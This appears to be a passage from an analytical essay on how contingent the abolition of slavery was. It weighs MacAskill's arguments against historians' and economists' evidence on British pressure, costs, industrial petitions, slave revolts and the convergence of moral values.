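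MacAskill thinks the later stages of abolition still depended a good deal on chance. He cites the historian Michael Taylor, who argues that emancipation could have taken many more decades. In 1824 the leading abolitionist Fowell Buxton would reportedly have been content to see slavery end within seventy years. Taylor also suggests that the campaign might have stalled altogether if it had not won by 1838, because two of its most important leaders, William Wilberforce and Zachary Macaulay, had died by then. Buxton's position is persuasive evidence that emancipation could have been delayed, but the leaders' deaths are less persuasive evidence that the campaign might have stalled. Wilberforce died in 1833, and the movement was still strong enough five years later to bring apprenticeship to an early end.

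### British pressure on other states

Abolition in Britain alone would not have ended slavery elsewhere, and at first other countries mostly took over the slave trade that Britain had given up. Slave ships carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic per decade from 1811 to 1850. Traders could usually escape the Royal Navy by changing flags, since international law protected merchant ships in peacetime. Britain therefore bribed and pressured other governments into treaties that allowed its navy to search their ships. When that failed, it acted alone, against Portuguese ships from 1839 and Brazilian ships from 1845.

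Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) summarises new archival work on these patrols by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan. At their peak, around 1850, the patrols took up more than 14 percent of the fleet. They captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people, but reduced the trade only modestly. The big change came in 1850, when Brazil, the largest remaining market, outlawed imports. The naval historian Anthony Sullivan's timeline in *Britain's War Against the Slave Trade* shows that this closely followed the use of force. That year, a British squadron seized slave ships in Brazilian waters, and Brazil began to enforce its new law. Parliament had also just voted down a motion to withdraw the patrols. Cuba enforced its own ban in 1867, also under British pressure.

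Brown draws the very strong conclusion from this history that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Kaufmann and Pape are a little more cautious about the slave trade, crediting direct British efforts with eliminating about 80 percent of it and independent French and American decisions with the rest. Denmark passed a law against its own slave trade as early as 1792, but its ministers acted partly because they expected Britain and France to do the same soon and then put pressure on smaller countries.

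By the middle of the century, the norm had also begun to spread by agreement. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), a history of humanitarian intervention, finds a growing international consensus from the mid-1840s that slavery was a crime against humanity. This consensus emerged from decades of negotiation over the slave trade, so it depended at least partly on British pressure.

### What abolition cost

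The slave trade was flourishing when the British campaign against it began. In the 1790s European colonies in the West Indies, the United States and Brazil imported 771,000 slaves, only slightly fewer than in the record decade before. British ships carried 52 percent of all slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies grew 55 percent of the world's sugar in 1805–1806. Both shares were rising. These figures are evidence against the view, close to one the historian Eric Williams proposed in 1944, that slavery was already dying when Parliament acted and the campaign only hastened its end. According to a review of his work quoted by The Victorian Web, the historian David Brion Davis thought Britain could have dominated the trade and outproduced Cuba and Brazil.

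Parliament paid slave-owners £20 million in compensation, and the people they had enslaved received nothing. Marginal Revolution puts the sum at about 5 percent of GDP, and MacAskill puts it at 40 percent of the Treasury's annual spending. These figures can both be right because the state was then a much smaller part of the economy. The government borrowed most of the money and finished repaying the debt only in 2015.

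Kaufmann and Pape estimate that the campaign against the slave trade cost Britain 1.78 percent of its national income a year, on average, from 1808 to 1867. They break this down as follows:

| Source of loss | Percent of national income per year |
|---|---|
| Naval, diplomatic and legal costs of suppression | 0.05 |
| Compensation to planters | 0.09 |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08 |
| Lost slave trade, including supplies to traders | 0.55 |
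| Reduced exports to West Africa | 0.17 |
| Reduced exports to the British West Indies | 0.54 |
| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23 |
| Higher sugar prices for British consumers | 0.24 |

These items add up to 1.95 percent, not 1.78. The difference equals the figure for exports to West Africa, so Kaufmann and Pape may have left that item out to avoid counting some of the supplies to slave traders twice. The compensation figure agrees with the other sources, since 0.09 percent a year for sixty years comes to 5.4 percent of one year's income.

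MacAskill writes that *enforcing* abolition cost almost 2 percent of national income, several times what Britain now spends on foreign aid, but most of that total is business that British merchants, shippers and manufacturers gave up. Suppression and compensation together cost only 0.14 percent a year, less than the average of 0.23 percent that rich countries gave in untied aid between 1975 and 1996, according to Kaufmann and Pape. The lost business was a real sacrifice, but it is harder to measure than government spending because one has to guess what the trade would have earned and what else people did with their ships and money.

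About 5,000 Britons also died in the suppression effort, mostly from disease. Many people in Britain knew that abolition would be expensive. When 769 Sheffield cutlers petitioned against the slave trade in 1789, they said they expected to lose exports to Africa. Gwee and Tan studied the parliamentary votes on ending the patrols and found that ideology best explained support for keeping them.

The costs make it hard to believe that economic interest alone pushed Britain into abolition, but they don't show that abolition was an accident. A country that accepts such losses for sixty years may have a very strong moral conviction, and if that conviction was bound to develop, perhaps abolition was too. Kaufmann and Pape, however, think that most of the committed abolitionists were trying to save England from divine punishment for many sins, of which slavery was only one, and that they succeeded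 because of the balance between the political parties. Brown points out that an ordinary supporter also gave up very little. Someone in Nottingham could sign a petition against slavery, feel virtuous and notice no consequences. The total cost was large, but it was spread over millions of people and several decades, and the owners, who had most to lose, received compensation.

### How contingent does Brown think abolition was?

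Wyman-McCarthy quotes Brown's *Moral Capital* as calling the origins of the movement "deeply contingent". MacAskill quotes a stronger passage from the book that calls the movement a historical accident that might just as easily never have happened. Brown told 80,000 Hours that the changes of the nineteenth century were "actually very unlikely". But he told Asterisk that today's consensus against slavery was not inevitable, then added, "I'm not saying that it was unlikely or highly contingent".

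The phrase "deeply contingent" describes how the British movement began, while the remark to Asterisk concerns abolition in the Americas and the worldwide consensus that followed. Someone could consistently think that the movement was unlikely and that slavery would probably have ended without it. "Very unlikely" is harder to reconcile with "I'm not saying that it was unlikely", since both phrases seem to cover the nineteenth-century abolitions. Brown seems to firmly reject inevitability but have no settled view of the odds.

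He also makes fairly modest claims about how long slavery might have lasted. He told Asterisk that it could have continued well into the twentieth century, and told Wiblin the early part of that century. He doesn't set a final date, because he thinks it wishful to suppose that people would have stopped exploiting slaves just because machines had made them less useful. But his evidence is mostly about how strong slavery was in the nineteenth century. It supports a delay of several generations much better than it supports the possibility that slavery would never have ended, and MacAskill's measure of contingency depends mainly on that possibility.

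### What MacAskill makes of the case

Brown and MacAskill both think abolition needed the right people as well as the right conditions, as Wyman-McCarthy notes, but Brown puts more weight on the moment and MacAskill on the activists' choices. Brown calls Clarkson essential to the movement that emerged, but he also told Asterisk that if Clarkson had died of smallpox at six, Britain might still have had an antislavery movement, though a different one. MacAskill sees Lay and later campaigners as examples of what a few determined people can do, but if Brown is right, their success also depended on Britain losing a war when it did.

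MacAskill's conclusion in *What We Owe the Future* is more careful than summaries often suggest. He writes that "we should be open to the striking idea that abolition was a contingent event". In an interview reported in Just Impact's *Reclaiming Moral Capital*, he said that abolition was "at least arguably" significantly contingent. He is confident only that abolition was not a more or less inevitable result of economic change.

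MacAskill considers three other views. The first is that abolition was part of general moral progress. He doubts this because Europeans built the Atlantic slave system after slavery had died out in much of western Europe, and because reformers in China repeatedly restricted slavery only for later dynasties to revive it. The second, which he attributes to the historian David Eltis, is that the spread of liberal ideas made abolition very likely, since people who believed in equal rights could not comfortably go on defending slavery. The third, which he attributes to Brown, is that slavery might well have lasted to this day without the particular campaign that took place. That claim goes further than what Brown told Asterisk.

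MacAskill's reply to the liberal explanation is that people can live with moral inconsistency for a very long time. The United States, for example, conscripted men for the Vietnam War and still allows forced labour as a punishment for crime. Independent movements in several liberal countries would have been good evidence for Eltis's view, but France is a weak example. Although Montesquieu and Condorcet both denounced slavery, Jacques Pierre Brissot founded the French abolitionist society after visiting London and meeting Clarkson, and Napoleon reversed the French abolition of 1794 after only eight years. French liberals might still have acted without the British, and organising against slavery in Massachusetts and Pennsylvania began in the 1770s, before the London committee existed.

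MacAskill concludes that the liberal explanation and the explanation from a particular campaign both have merit, and that abolition was not preordained on either one. That is true, but the campaign explanation supports his wider argument better. If liberal ideas made abolition very likely, and many thousands of people in several countries pushed for it, then abolition depended on human action, but not on the few specific actions that his definition of contingency requires. Only the campaign explanation suggests that a few people changed the values of the whole world.

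Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* objects that MacAskill credits moral entrepreneurs with what revolution, war and payments to slave-owners achieved. He singles out Lay but does not mention Abraham Lincoln or Toussaint Louverture, the leader of the Haitian Revolution. This is a little unfair, since MacAskill names enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery and discusses the compensation and a revolt in Jamaica. But the objection does identify a weakness in abolition as a model for reformers. The campaigners persuaded the British public, but Brazil closed its market to the slave trade after British warships had entered its waters. If Clarkson's committee had campaigned just as eloquently in a country with a small navy, far fewer people outside that country would have been freed.

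## Would economic change or slave revolt have ended slavery anyway?

A campaign against slavery that was very unlikely to form could still matter little in the long run if something else would soon have ended slavery. Economic change might have left slavery without powerful defenders in Britain, or revolts by enslaved people might have made it too costly to keep.

### Williams, Drescher and Davis

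The Trinidadian historian Eric Williams gave the classic economic explanation of abolition in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944). He argued that profits from slavery helped to finance British industry, which then grew until it no longer needed them. In the version of his argument that the political scientists Figueroa and Fouka present in *Structural Transformation and Value Change* (2023), the decisive factor was the share of national income that came from the colonies. As that share fell, manufacturers grew hostile to the monopolies that protected colonial sugar, new producers such as Brazil cut into its profits, and the planters lost their allies in the British middle class.

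Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that Parliament had abolished a flourishing trade against Britain's economic interest. Figures from around 1800 support him, and there is little evidence of decline even just before emancipation. *Slave Revolts and the Abolition of Slavery in the British Empire* (Leon-Ablan, 2024) compares each colony's sugar exports to Britain in 1826 and 1831. Guyana's rose substantially, Jamaica's fell only slightly, and Jamaican planters were still investing heavily.

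This is a good reply to the claim that the sugar colonies were dying, but a weaker one to the claim about shares. If sugar income grows by 1 percent a year and industrial income by 4 percent, the planters get richer while the country depends on them less. Recent research that Figueroa and Fouka cite also supports the first half of Williams's account, that wealth from slaveholding sped up the move from farming to industry.

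David Brion Davis argued that abolition served the new factory owners ideologically. They depended on free wage labour, and condemning its opposite, slavery, made their own system look natural and just, although few of them can have reasoned this way consciously. The potter Josiah Wedgwood, a famous abolitionist, ran his own works autocratically. Davis's theory doesn't require slavery to be unprofitable, so Drescher's figures don't count against it. But it is very hard to test, because it attributes to people a motive they did not recognise.

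MacAskill rejects the economic explanation. Logos' *What We Owe the Past*, a Marxist-influenced critique of his book, criticizes him for dismissing Williams out of hand. It points out that he cites the historian Robin Blackburn against Williams, although Blackburn described his findings as consistent with a strong version of the "Williams thesis". But that label covers both the claim that slavery helped to build British industry and the claim that industry then brought slavery down. Blackburn's book is about how the slave system grew, so he probably meant the first claim, and MacAskill only needs to deny the second.

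### Did industrial places petition more?

Figueroa and Fouka begin with a model of when a group joins a campaign. Let v be the value the group places on abolition, y the income it draws from slavery, c the cost of taking part, and Δπ the amount by which its help raises the chance of success. The group joins if

v > y + c / Δπ.

Quakers joined first because their v was so high. Industrialists had fairly strong antislavery values and little income from slavery, but at first they had little influence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that their v is 10, y is 2 and c is 1. If Δπ is 0.1, the right-hand side is 12 and the industrialists stay out. If growing wealth doubles their influence to 0.2, the right-hand side drops to 7 and they join, although none of them has changed their mind about slavery. Each new group also makes it easier for the next one to join, so the campaign can grow quickly once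 it has some powerful members.

To test this, they collected 12,124 antislavery petitions that Parliament received in fourteen campaign years between 1788 and 1833, and matched them to 9,134 parishes in England and Wales. No yearly record of local industry exists for those years, so they used two substitute measures. The first multiplies the share of a parish that lies over coal by national coal consumption in that year. The second multiplies the logarithm of the number of water mills in the parish in the fifteenth century by an index of national industrial output. They compared changes within parishes over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between parishes.

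Over the whole period, petitions increased about 19 percent more in parishes entirely or mostly over coal than in parishes with no coal. They increased about 21 percent more in parishes with ten medieval mills than in parishes with none. The coal estimate fell by about a third and the mill estimate by about a fifth after adjusting for terrain, soil, and distance to London, ports and rivers.

Places with medieval mills may have differed in other ways that mattered later, so Figueroa and Fouka also predicted where mills would stand from the slope of the land and the amount of water draining through it. This made the estimated effect about twenty times larger. They suggest this is because old mills were most likely to become factories in steep, wet places, and because medieval records are a poor measure of water power. Both explanations are plausible, but with such a large change, the direction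 of the effect is much more trustworthy than its size.

Industrial parishes also sent more petitions for parliamentary reform and for the rights of Catholics and Protestant Dissenters, but not more petitions in defence of slavery. So growing towns weren't just petitioning more about everything.

### Manufacturers in Manchester and in Parliament

Parish-level figures don't show which residents signed the petitions, and the signatures from an industrial town might have come mostly from its workers. A fire at Westminster in 1834 destroyed most of the originals, but an 1806 petition from Manchester with 2,348 names survives. Family historians have matched 312 of the signatories to trade directories, which give an occupation for 281. Manufacturers were the largest group, with 43 names, followed by textile workers with 42. About 7.8 percent of the town's manufacturers signed, compared with 0.5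 percent of its textile workers.

Manufacturers also signed earlier, on page 3 on average, compared with page 5 for people in other known occupations. Since signatories usually had to walk to an inn or a shop to sign, Figueroa and Fouka take an early signature as a sign of commitment. They concede that organisers may instead have wanted important names at the top. The gap in signing rates is also probably overstated, because a directory was more likely to list a factory owner than a weaver, and seven in eight signatories have no known occupation.

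Evidence from the beginning of the movement is more direct. Of 3,463 men with entries in the *Oxford Dictionary of National Biography* who were adults by 1787, 162 subscribed to the new society against the slave trade. Being a Quaker was the strongest predictor of subscribing, followed by having an interest in manufacturing. Manufacturers gave the most money.

Figueroa and Fouka could identify only 25 industrialists among 546 MPs in the Parliament that passed the Act of 1833. They counted an MP as antislavery if he had voted at least once for a shorter apprenticeship or lower compensation to slave-owners. Industrialists were 36 percentage points more likely than other MPs to have done so, or 27 points after allowing for party, religion, slave-owning and the character of the constituency. This is a large difference, but among 25 men it amounts to only seven to nine more antislavery MPs.

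Figueroa and Fouka also measured "universalist" morality in nearly 7,800 speeches by counting words about harm and fairness and subtracting words about loyalty and authority. Industrialists scored higher, even outside debates on slavery, but this evidence is thin. Comparing speeches within the same debate cut the difference by about half, and it was no longer statistically significant. All the characteristics of MPs together explained about 0.2 percent of the variation between speeches. Slave-owning MPs scored no lower than others, which is some evidence against the idea that people simply adopt the values that suit their income.

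MPs' recorded views on free trade did not predict their votes on slavery, and textile manufacturers, who needed imported cotton, voted much like other industrialists. This counts against one part of Williams's account, at least for 1833. If manufacturers opposed slavery because they wanted to end colonial protection, free traders should have voted against it too. *Free-Trade Ideology and Transatlantic Abolitionism* (Palen, 2015) describes the many conflicting ways historians have connected free trade with abolition, and a test on one Parliament can't settle them all.

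### Support for a campaign is not a forecast of abolition

These findings are good evidence that industrial growth increased support for abolition. They can't show that abolition was bound to happen, because every parish in the study was in a country that already had an antislavery movement, and the petitions come from years when campaigners were asking for them. Thomas Clarkson encouraged the one from Manchester, in reply to a petition from the other side. Without him, Manchester might have petitioned a few years later, or its manufacturers might have spent their energy on parliamentary reform.

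The statistical method also leaves out most of what someone who thinks abolition was inevitable would want to explain. By 1833 abolition was popular all over the country, including in places with neither coal nor mills. Figueroa and Fouka remove this nationwide rise in support from their estimates to isolate the effect of local industry. Explaining the petitions also doesn't fully explain the law, since the number of petitions from a constituency did not predict how its MP voted.

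Industry could also strengthen slavery. Lancashire's mills bought cotton grown by slaves in the American South, where the enslaved population rose from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Industrialisation created British manufacturers who could oppose slavery in the West Indies without much financial loss, but it also made slavery in Mississippi far more profitable. Someone who knew only that the world was about to industrialise would have had little reason to predict that slavery would end everywhere.

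The evidence does make it less likely that abolition depended entirely on a dozen men in London. The industrial parishes were organising for other reforms at the same time, and their leading citizens had money, some sympathy for the cause and little to lose from abolition. If Clarkson's committee had never met, a later campaigner would have found a large audience. Figueroa and Fouka cannot explain why manufacturers held these values, so the existence of that audience may itself have been a historical accident, though a much larger one than the founding of one committee.

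### Moral argument and a workable alternative

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants proposes a different kind of structural condition in "Moral Argument Is Not Enough" (2010). He argues that people only came to see slavery as a wrong that someone ought to stop once free wage labour offered a workable alternative. Until then, they saw it as a natural and necessary part of economic life, and could regret it much as they regretted poverty or disease. Critics had known for centuries what was wrong with slavery, so he thinks neither better arguments nor unusually good people can explain why opinion turned when it did.

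This fits the long record of unease without action better than moral insight does. It also helps explain why so much of the British argument was about work. Adam Smith had claimed in 1776 that a person who can own nothing has no interest except to eat as much and work as little as possible. If Smith was right, employers could give up slaves at little cost, and defenders of slavery could no longer argue that it was necessary.

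Pleasants's claim is about what moral argument needed to succeed, so it doesn't make the campaigners unnecessary. People can have an alternative to slavery for a very long time without being persuaded to use it. The northern United States had a free-labour economy for decades, yet the South grew more attached to slavery, and southern planters did not conclude that they could manage without slaves. Most workers in England had been legally free for centuries before anyone there campaigned against slavery in the colonies.

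How contingent abolition was depends largely on how widely wage labour would have spread as an alternative to slavery. If every industrial economy comes to rely on wage labour, each will at some point meet the condition that Pleasants describes, and reformers will get many chances, which makes eventual abolition more likely. But two of the largest industrial states of the twentieth century returned to forced labour even though wage labour was available to them. Nazi Germany put millions of foreigners to work in its factories and on its farms, and the Soviet Union ran a vast system of labour camps.

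### What MacAskill leaves out

MacAskill discusses resistance by enslaved people only briefly. He writes that a full account would cover "the countless acts of resistance, subversion, and bravery by enslaved people throughout history", and names Frederick Douglass, Sojourner Truth, Harriet Tubman and the Brazilian Luís Gama among the formerly enslaved people who campaigned against slavery. He then sets the subject aside to focus on what is harder to explain. Following Brown, he finds it unsurprising that slaves resisted, but surprising that people who benefited from slavery attacked it. Slaves had also resisted in many earlier societies, so resistance alone cannot explain why a campaign succeeded in Britain in the early nineteenth century.

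Eric Schliesser objects at Crooked Timber that MacAskill's book treats slave revolts mainly as encouraging or holding back moral change, as if they had no power of their own. He adds that it mentions the Haitian Revolution largely in the endnotes and never explains it, and he can't recall any mention of the American Civil War. Logos also criticizes the book for mentioning the resistance of the enslaved only in passing and for generally avoiding politics. For example, it says MacAskill leaves out the radicalism of Benjamin Lay, who, according to his biographer Marcus Rediker, rejected market values along with slavery.

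MacAskill's selection makes sense for explaining why abolitionism began where it did, but it is harder to defend in an argument about contingency. To judge whether slavery would have ended without the British campaign, one has to consider every other way it might have ended, including the unsurprising ones. The Civil War freed nearly four million people, about five times as many as the Act of 1833. If war and revolt could end slavery without changing the moral views of those who profited from it, abolition depended less on moral persuasion than MacAskill suggests in chapter 3.

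### Did Caribbean revolts change votes in Parliament?

Leon-Ablan tried to measure what revolts contributed to the British Act. In an unfinished draft, he proposes that a revolt lowered the price of slaves in the colony where it happened, because it destroyed buildings and crops, raised the cost of troops and made another revolt seem likelier. Owners in Britain, who already found their Caribbean property hard to sell, would then have been more willing to exchange it for compensation, and would have told their MPs so.

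He looked at revolts between 1823 and 1832 that involved at least a thousand people, including the 1823 rising in Demerara, in what is now Guyana, and the Baptist War in Jamaica, which began on 27 December 1831. Compensation records show where slave-owners lived and in which colony they held slaves. He could therefore count how many residents of each of 192 borough constituencies in England and Wales owned slaves in a colony where there had been a revolt.

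The final bill passed its second reading unopposed, so there is no record of which MPs were for or against it. Leon-Ablan instead used seven earlier votes from June and July 1833, counting a constituency as supporting the abolitionists if it had an MP who sided with them in at least one. Doubling the number of exposed owners in a constituency raised the likelihood of support by about nine percentage points, after allowing for the total number of owners, local petitions, the county and changes in sugar exports. Of the 192 constituencies, 89 supported the abolitionists, and he attributes 37 to 43 of those to the revolts, or more than two-fifths.

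Jamaica allows a closer comparison because the Baptist War affected only four parishes in the north-west. Owners with slaves in those parishes probably resembled owners with slaves elsewhere on the island, yet the effect appeared in this comparison too. Leon-Ablan also found that exposed constituencies were no more likely to elect candidates who had promised beforehand to support abolition, which makes it less likely that these constituencies were simply more progressive.

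Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Leon-Ablan reports no significant effect for owners in Barbados, Antigua and St Vincent, which he treats as colonies without large revolts. But the estimate for St Vincent is larger than the one for Jamaica and is not significant only because it is less precise, so the contrast between colonies with and without revolts is not very clear. His appendix also lists unrest among thousands of slaves in Antigua in 1831. Jamaican slave prices fell after a revolt in the winter of 1823–24, as his theory predicts, but the price series ends in 1827, well before the Baptist War.

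A bigger problem is that the votes don't fit the motive well. An owner who hoped for a good price should have wanted generous compensation and a long apprenticeship, during which his former slaves would keep working for him. The abolitionist side in these votes wanted less of both, and one amendment would have cut the compensation from £20 million to £15 million. Figueroa and Fouka also found that MPs who owned slaves were about 20 percentage points less likely to vote with the abolitionists, which counts against a theory in which owners pushed for abolition. Leon-Ablan may be right that revolts increased support for abolition but wrong about the reason. For example, news of the revolts and the savage reprisals that followed might have turned people in the exposed towns against slavery.

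Even if the estimate is correct, revolt might not have ended British slavery without a campaign against it. The rebels in Demerara had heard a rumour that the king had freed them and that the planters were hiding the news. The rumour grew out of the debate in Britain, so without British abolitionists there might have been fewer revolts. Owners also couldn't have welcomed compensation unless Parliament was prepared to offer it, and campaigners had put emancipation on Parliament's agenda. Revolt and campaign seem to have strengthened each other, so it's hard to say what either would have achieved alone.

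### Did any country abolish slavery without Britain?

Haiti is a plain counterexample to Brown's claim that no country abolished slavery independently of British example or force, which would give the British movement enormous responsibility for ending slavery. In August 1791 enslaved people rose in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, then the richest sugar producer in the world. Two years later, French officials there proclaimed emancipation, partly because they needed black soldiers against Spanish and British invaders. The British army occupied parts of the colony until 1798 and maintained slavery where it could. Napoleon sent an army in 1802 to regain control, but the former slaves defeated it. Haiti became independent in 1804 as a country without slavery, before Britain had banned even its own slave trade.

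Revolt ended slavery in Haiti, but other slave societies could not easily have repeated it. Nearly nine in ten people in Saint-Domingue, as the colony was then called, were enslaved, and revolution had divided the colony's rulers and drawn in foreign armies. In the American South, only about a third of the people were enslaved. The enslaved share of Jamaica's population was much closer to Saint-Domingue's, yet the authorities there crushed the slave revolt known as the Baptist War within weeks. Haiti's freedom also did little to weaken slavery worldwide, because planters in Cuba and Brazil expanded to supply the sugar that Saint-Domingue no longer exported.

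France's abolition of 1794 followed directly from these events. The National Convention extended to all French colonies the freedom that rebels had already won in one. French abolitionists had learned from the British, but Britain had not yet abolished slavery or the slave trade, and it contributed mainly by threatening the colony from outside. The decree is better evidence that revolt and war could end slavery than that a liberal society would reach abolition by its own reasoning. It is also poor evidence that abolition would last, since Napoleon soon reversed it and France did not abolish slavery for good until 1848.

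The northern American states are the best case of peaceful abolition without a British lead. Vermont's constitution banned adult slavery in 1777, Pennsylvania passed a gradual abolition law in 1780, the Massachusetts courts had effectively ended slavery by 1783, and Connecticut and Rhode Island passed gradual abolition laws in 1784. All this happened before the London committee existed. One objection is that these were states, not countries. Another is that Pennsylvania's Quakers belonged to the same transatlantic network as the London Quakers. The second objection is reasonable, but it implies that the cause was a network with several centres, which would have survived a failure in London.

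These states gave up relatively little, since slaves were a small part of their workforce. Even so, Pennsylvania freed only the children born after its law took effect, and only when they reached 28. Nothing similar happened in Virginia or South Carolina, where slavery was central to the economy.

Denmark's law of 1792 is a much weaker case. It banned only the slave trade, starting in 1803, and Denmark passed it expecting Britain to ban the trade too. Slavery itself continued in the Danish West Indies until 1848, when the governor proclaimed emancipation during a slave rebellion on St Croix.

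Brown's claim is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that, before Britain turned against slavery, no government peacefully and permanently abolished it in a place whose economy depended on it. None of the four cases contradicts that. On this version, Britain still played a central part in ending slavery around the world, but it does not get sole credit for the idea or the first successes.

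### Later, in part, or never

If no national movement had formed in Britain in the 1780s, the evidence strongly suggests that Britain would still have abolished slavery, probably several decades later. Manufacturers with little stake in slavery were gaining wealth and influence, revolts were making the colonies expensive to hold, and Pennsylvania's legislature had already set a precedent by acting against slavery. But these factors would not have led Britain to send warships to Brazil. Without a government willing to pay for that, slavery might have lasted much longer outside the British Empire than within it.

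Partial abolition is the outcome with the most precedents. Free and slave states coexisted in the United States for more than half a century, and Cuba's slave plantations flourished close to Haiti, where slavery had ended. Denmark banned the slave trade decades before it abolished slavery. It is easy to imagine the richest countries of the twentieth century banning slavery at home but still buying slave-grown sugar, cotton and coffee from abroad. Their consumers would have been comfortable with this, as many of their ancestors had been.

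The last possibility is that abolition would never have happened, which could mean either that no society would have abolished slavery or that some would not have. Even without a British movement, the chance that no society would have abolished it is tiny, since Haiti and the northern US states did so before Britain. The chance that some large societies would still allow it today could be substantial, and this is the chance that matters for MacAskill's claim that a worldwide ban was contingent. Slavery was profitable where it was most entrenched, and most revolts failed, so neither economic change nor revolt was guaranteed to end it everywhere.

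## Do other moral changes point to contingency or to convergence?

Abolition spread from so few centres that its worldwide history is close to a single case. Other moral questions offer more cases to compare. If societies with similar economies have answered a question differently, that suggests contingency. Agreement between societies with little contact suggests convergence, the tendency of separate societies to arrive at the same values from different starting points.

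### Vegetarianism in India

Apart from slavery, MacAskill's clearest example is the treatment of animals. In *What We Owe the Future*, he writes that Hinduism and Buddhism converged on vegetarianism as a way to show moral integrity. He told Patel that if the Industrial Revolution had happened in India rather than western Europe, there might be no widespread factory farming.

Economic development can't explain why so many Indians avoid meat. In a Pew Research Center survey of about 30,000 Indian adults in 2019 and 2020, 39 percent called themselves vegetarian. The share was 92 percent among Jains, 44 percent among Hindus and 8 percent among Muslims, although all three groups live in the same economy. Pakistan and Bangladesh, which belonged to British India until 1947 and are still fairly poor, have very few vegetarians by conviction. The difference seems to come mainly from religion. Adamson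 (2023), in *Indian Animal Ethics*, connects it with ahimsa, the ancient Indian principle of non-violence, which required people to avoid cruelty to animals.

This is good evidence that societies at a similar level of development can disagree about a serious moral question for a very long time. It is weaker evidence for MacAskill's guess about factory farming. Most Indian adults eat meat, India exports a lot of buffalo meat, and most of its eggs come from caged hens. An industrial revolution in India might have spared cattle and pigs, but perhaps not chickens, which make up most of the land animals people raise for food.

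People can also avoid meat for very different reasons. *Compassion and contamination* (Ruby, Heine and colleagues, 2013) studied cultural differences in vegetarianism. FoodNavigator's *Cultural differences* reports research of this kind, in which Western vegetarians were mainly concerned about animals and the environment, while Indian vegetarians cared more about spiritual contamination and respect for tradition. Someone who avoids meat because they believe it pollutes the eater need not object to how farmers treat the animal. Two societies could therefore converge on a practice but base it on different values.

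Hinduism and Buddhism aren't independent cases either, since they developed in the same part of the world, alongside Jainism, and influenced one another for centuries.

MacAskill's other examples are inconsistencies that modern societies tolerate. Most countries allow alcohol and tobacco but punish people for using other drugs, and people who are outraged by cruelty to dogs accept factory farms. Many treat flogging as a violation of human rights, but he asks whether readers would prefer several years in prison. Rich countries also disagree about some of these practices. Kuwait bans alcohol, and Singapore still canes offenders. So wealth does not determine every norm, but the main theories of convergence are only about broader attitudes to hierarchy, violence, the position of women and individual freedom.

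### Energy and security

Ian Morris, a historian and archaeologist at Stanford, argues in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015) that the way a society captures energy largely determines its values. He estimates that foragers captured about 5,000 kilocalories per person per day in food and fuel, and that farming societies rarely got much above 30,000. By 2000, people in the richest Western countries were using about 230,000.

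Morris argues that "each age gets the thought it needs", because each method of getting energy favours a certain kind of society. Foragers move around and own little, so they can walk away from anyone who tries to rule them, and they tend to dislike inequality of power or wealth. Farmers need people to work fixed land, defend it and pass it on, and their societies mostly came to accept kings, forced labour and the authority of husbands over wives. Industrial societies do better with mobile, educated workers of both sexes. They reject political and sexual hierarchy and are much less tolerant of violence, but they tolerate a good deal of inequality in wealth. Societies whose values suit their energy source grow richer and stronger, and the others copy them or lose to them.

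The start of farming is an unusually good test because people took it up independently in several parts of the world. The Aztecs and the Incas had no contact with Eurasia, but they too developed kings, nobles and forced labour. Like the lizards on the four Caribbean islands, these societies separately developed much the same forms, though the details varied a lot. Classical Athens, for example, was a farming society that gave its male citizens political equality while keeping large numbers of slaves.

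There is no such test for industrial values, since industrialisation began once, in Britain, and every later case followed from it. Where similar societies did develop independently, they accepted forced labour. To explain abolition, Morris needs the second half of his theory, about industrial values, which has only one independent case behind it. The link between industry and antislavery petitions in Britain fits the theory, but it is evidence from that same case. Morris could answer that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union tried other values for an industrial society and lost to liberal societies. This answer is less convincing because the outcome of the Second World War depended on so much besides values.

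The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel emphasise security more than energy. In *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005), they use the World Values Survey, which has questioned people in many countries since 1981, to describe two shifts. As societies industrialise, people move from traditional and religious values towards secular ones. When services and knowledge later replace factories, people move from "survival" values, which stress order and material safety, towards "self-expression". They argue that this is because people who grow up taking survival for granted care more about choosing how to live. Since people form many of their values when young, a country's values should change decades after it becomes rich, as one generation replaces another.

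Welzel later developed an index of what he calls emancipative values, which combines survey answers about independence or obedience in children, equality for women, tolerance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality, and giving people a say in public life. He thinks wealth and education make these freedoms more useful, so people come to value them and then demand the corresponding rights.

Inglehart did not expect every country to end up with the same values. In a 2000 study of 65 societies, he and the sociologist Wayne Baker found that economic development was associated with large changes in values, but that people's answers still reflected their society's Protestant, Catholic, Orthodox, Confucian or communist past. On this view, economic development moves societies' values in a similar direction from different starting points, and the differences between them may remain.

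### Is the liberal trend evidence of moral truth?

The philosopher Michael Huemer explains the same trend differently. In "A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skeptics" (2016), he argues that values around the world have become more liberal over the centuries on many issues at once, including slavery, judicial torture, wars of conquest and the exclusion of women from politics. He thinks the best explanation is that liberal values are correct and people have gradually been discovering this.

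Huemer replies to the sceptical argument that evolution and culture gave people their moral beliefs regardless of whether those beliefs are true. He argues that the change has been much too fast for genetic evolution to explain, and that cultural drift should have moved societies in various directions, or made them more liberal on some issues and less so on others. He reads the record as slow and uneven movement in one direction, which is what one would expect if people can see moral truth dimly, through a good deal of bias and self-interest.

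In "Explaining Historical Moral Convergence" (2020), the philosopher Jeroen Hopster replies that this convergence can be explained without moral truths. Societies have become more alike economically, teach their children similar things, and have learned from disasters such as the world wars. People also notice inconsistencies in their own views. A larger and more connected world needs norms that let strangers cooperate, and liberal norms do this fairly well.

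Hopster's argument counts against Huemer's conclusion but hardly against convergence, because if trade and cooperation favour liberal norms, many different histories might still have led to them. The two explanations differ on whether those norms would survive a change in conditions. If people are discovering a truth, their descendants should keep it whatever the economy looks like, but if liberal values are useful to industrial societies, people may drop them when they stop being useful.

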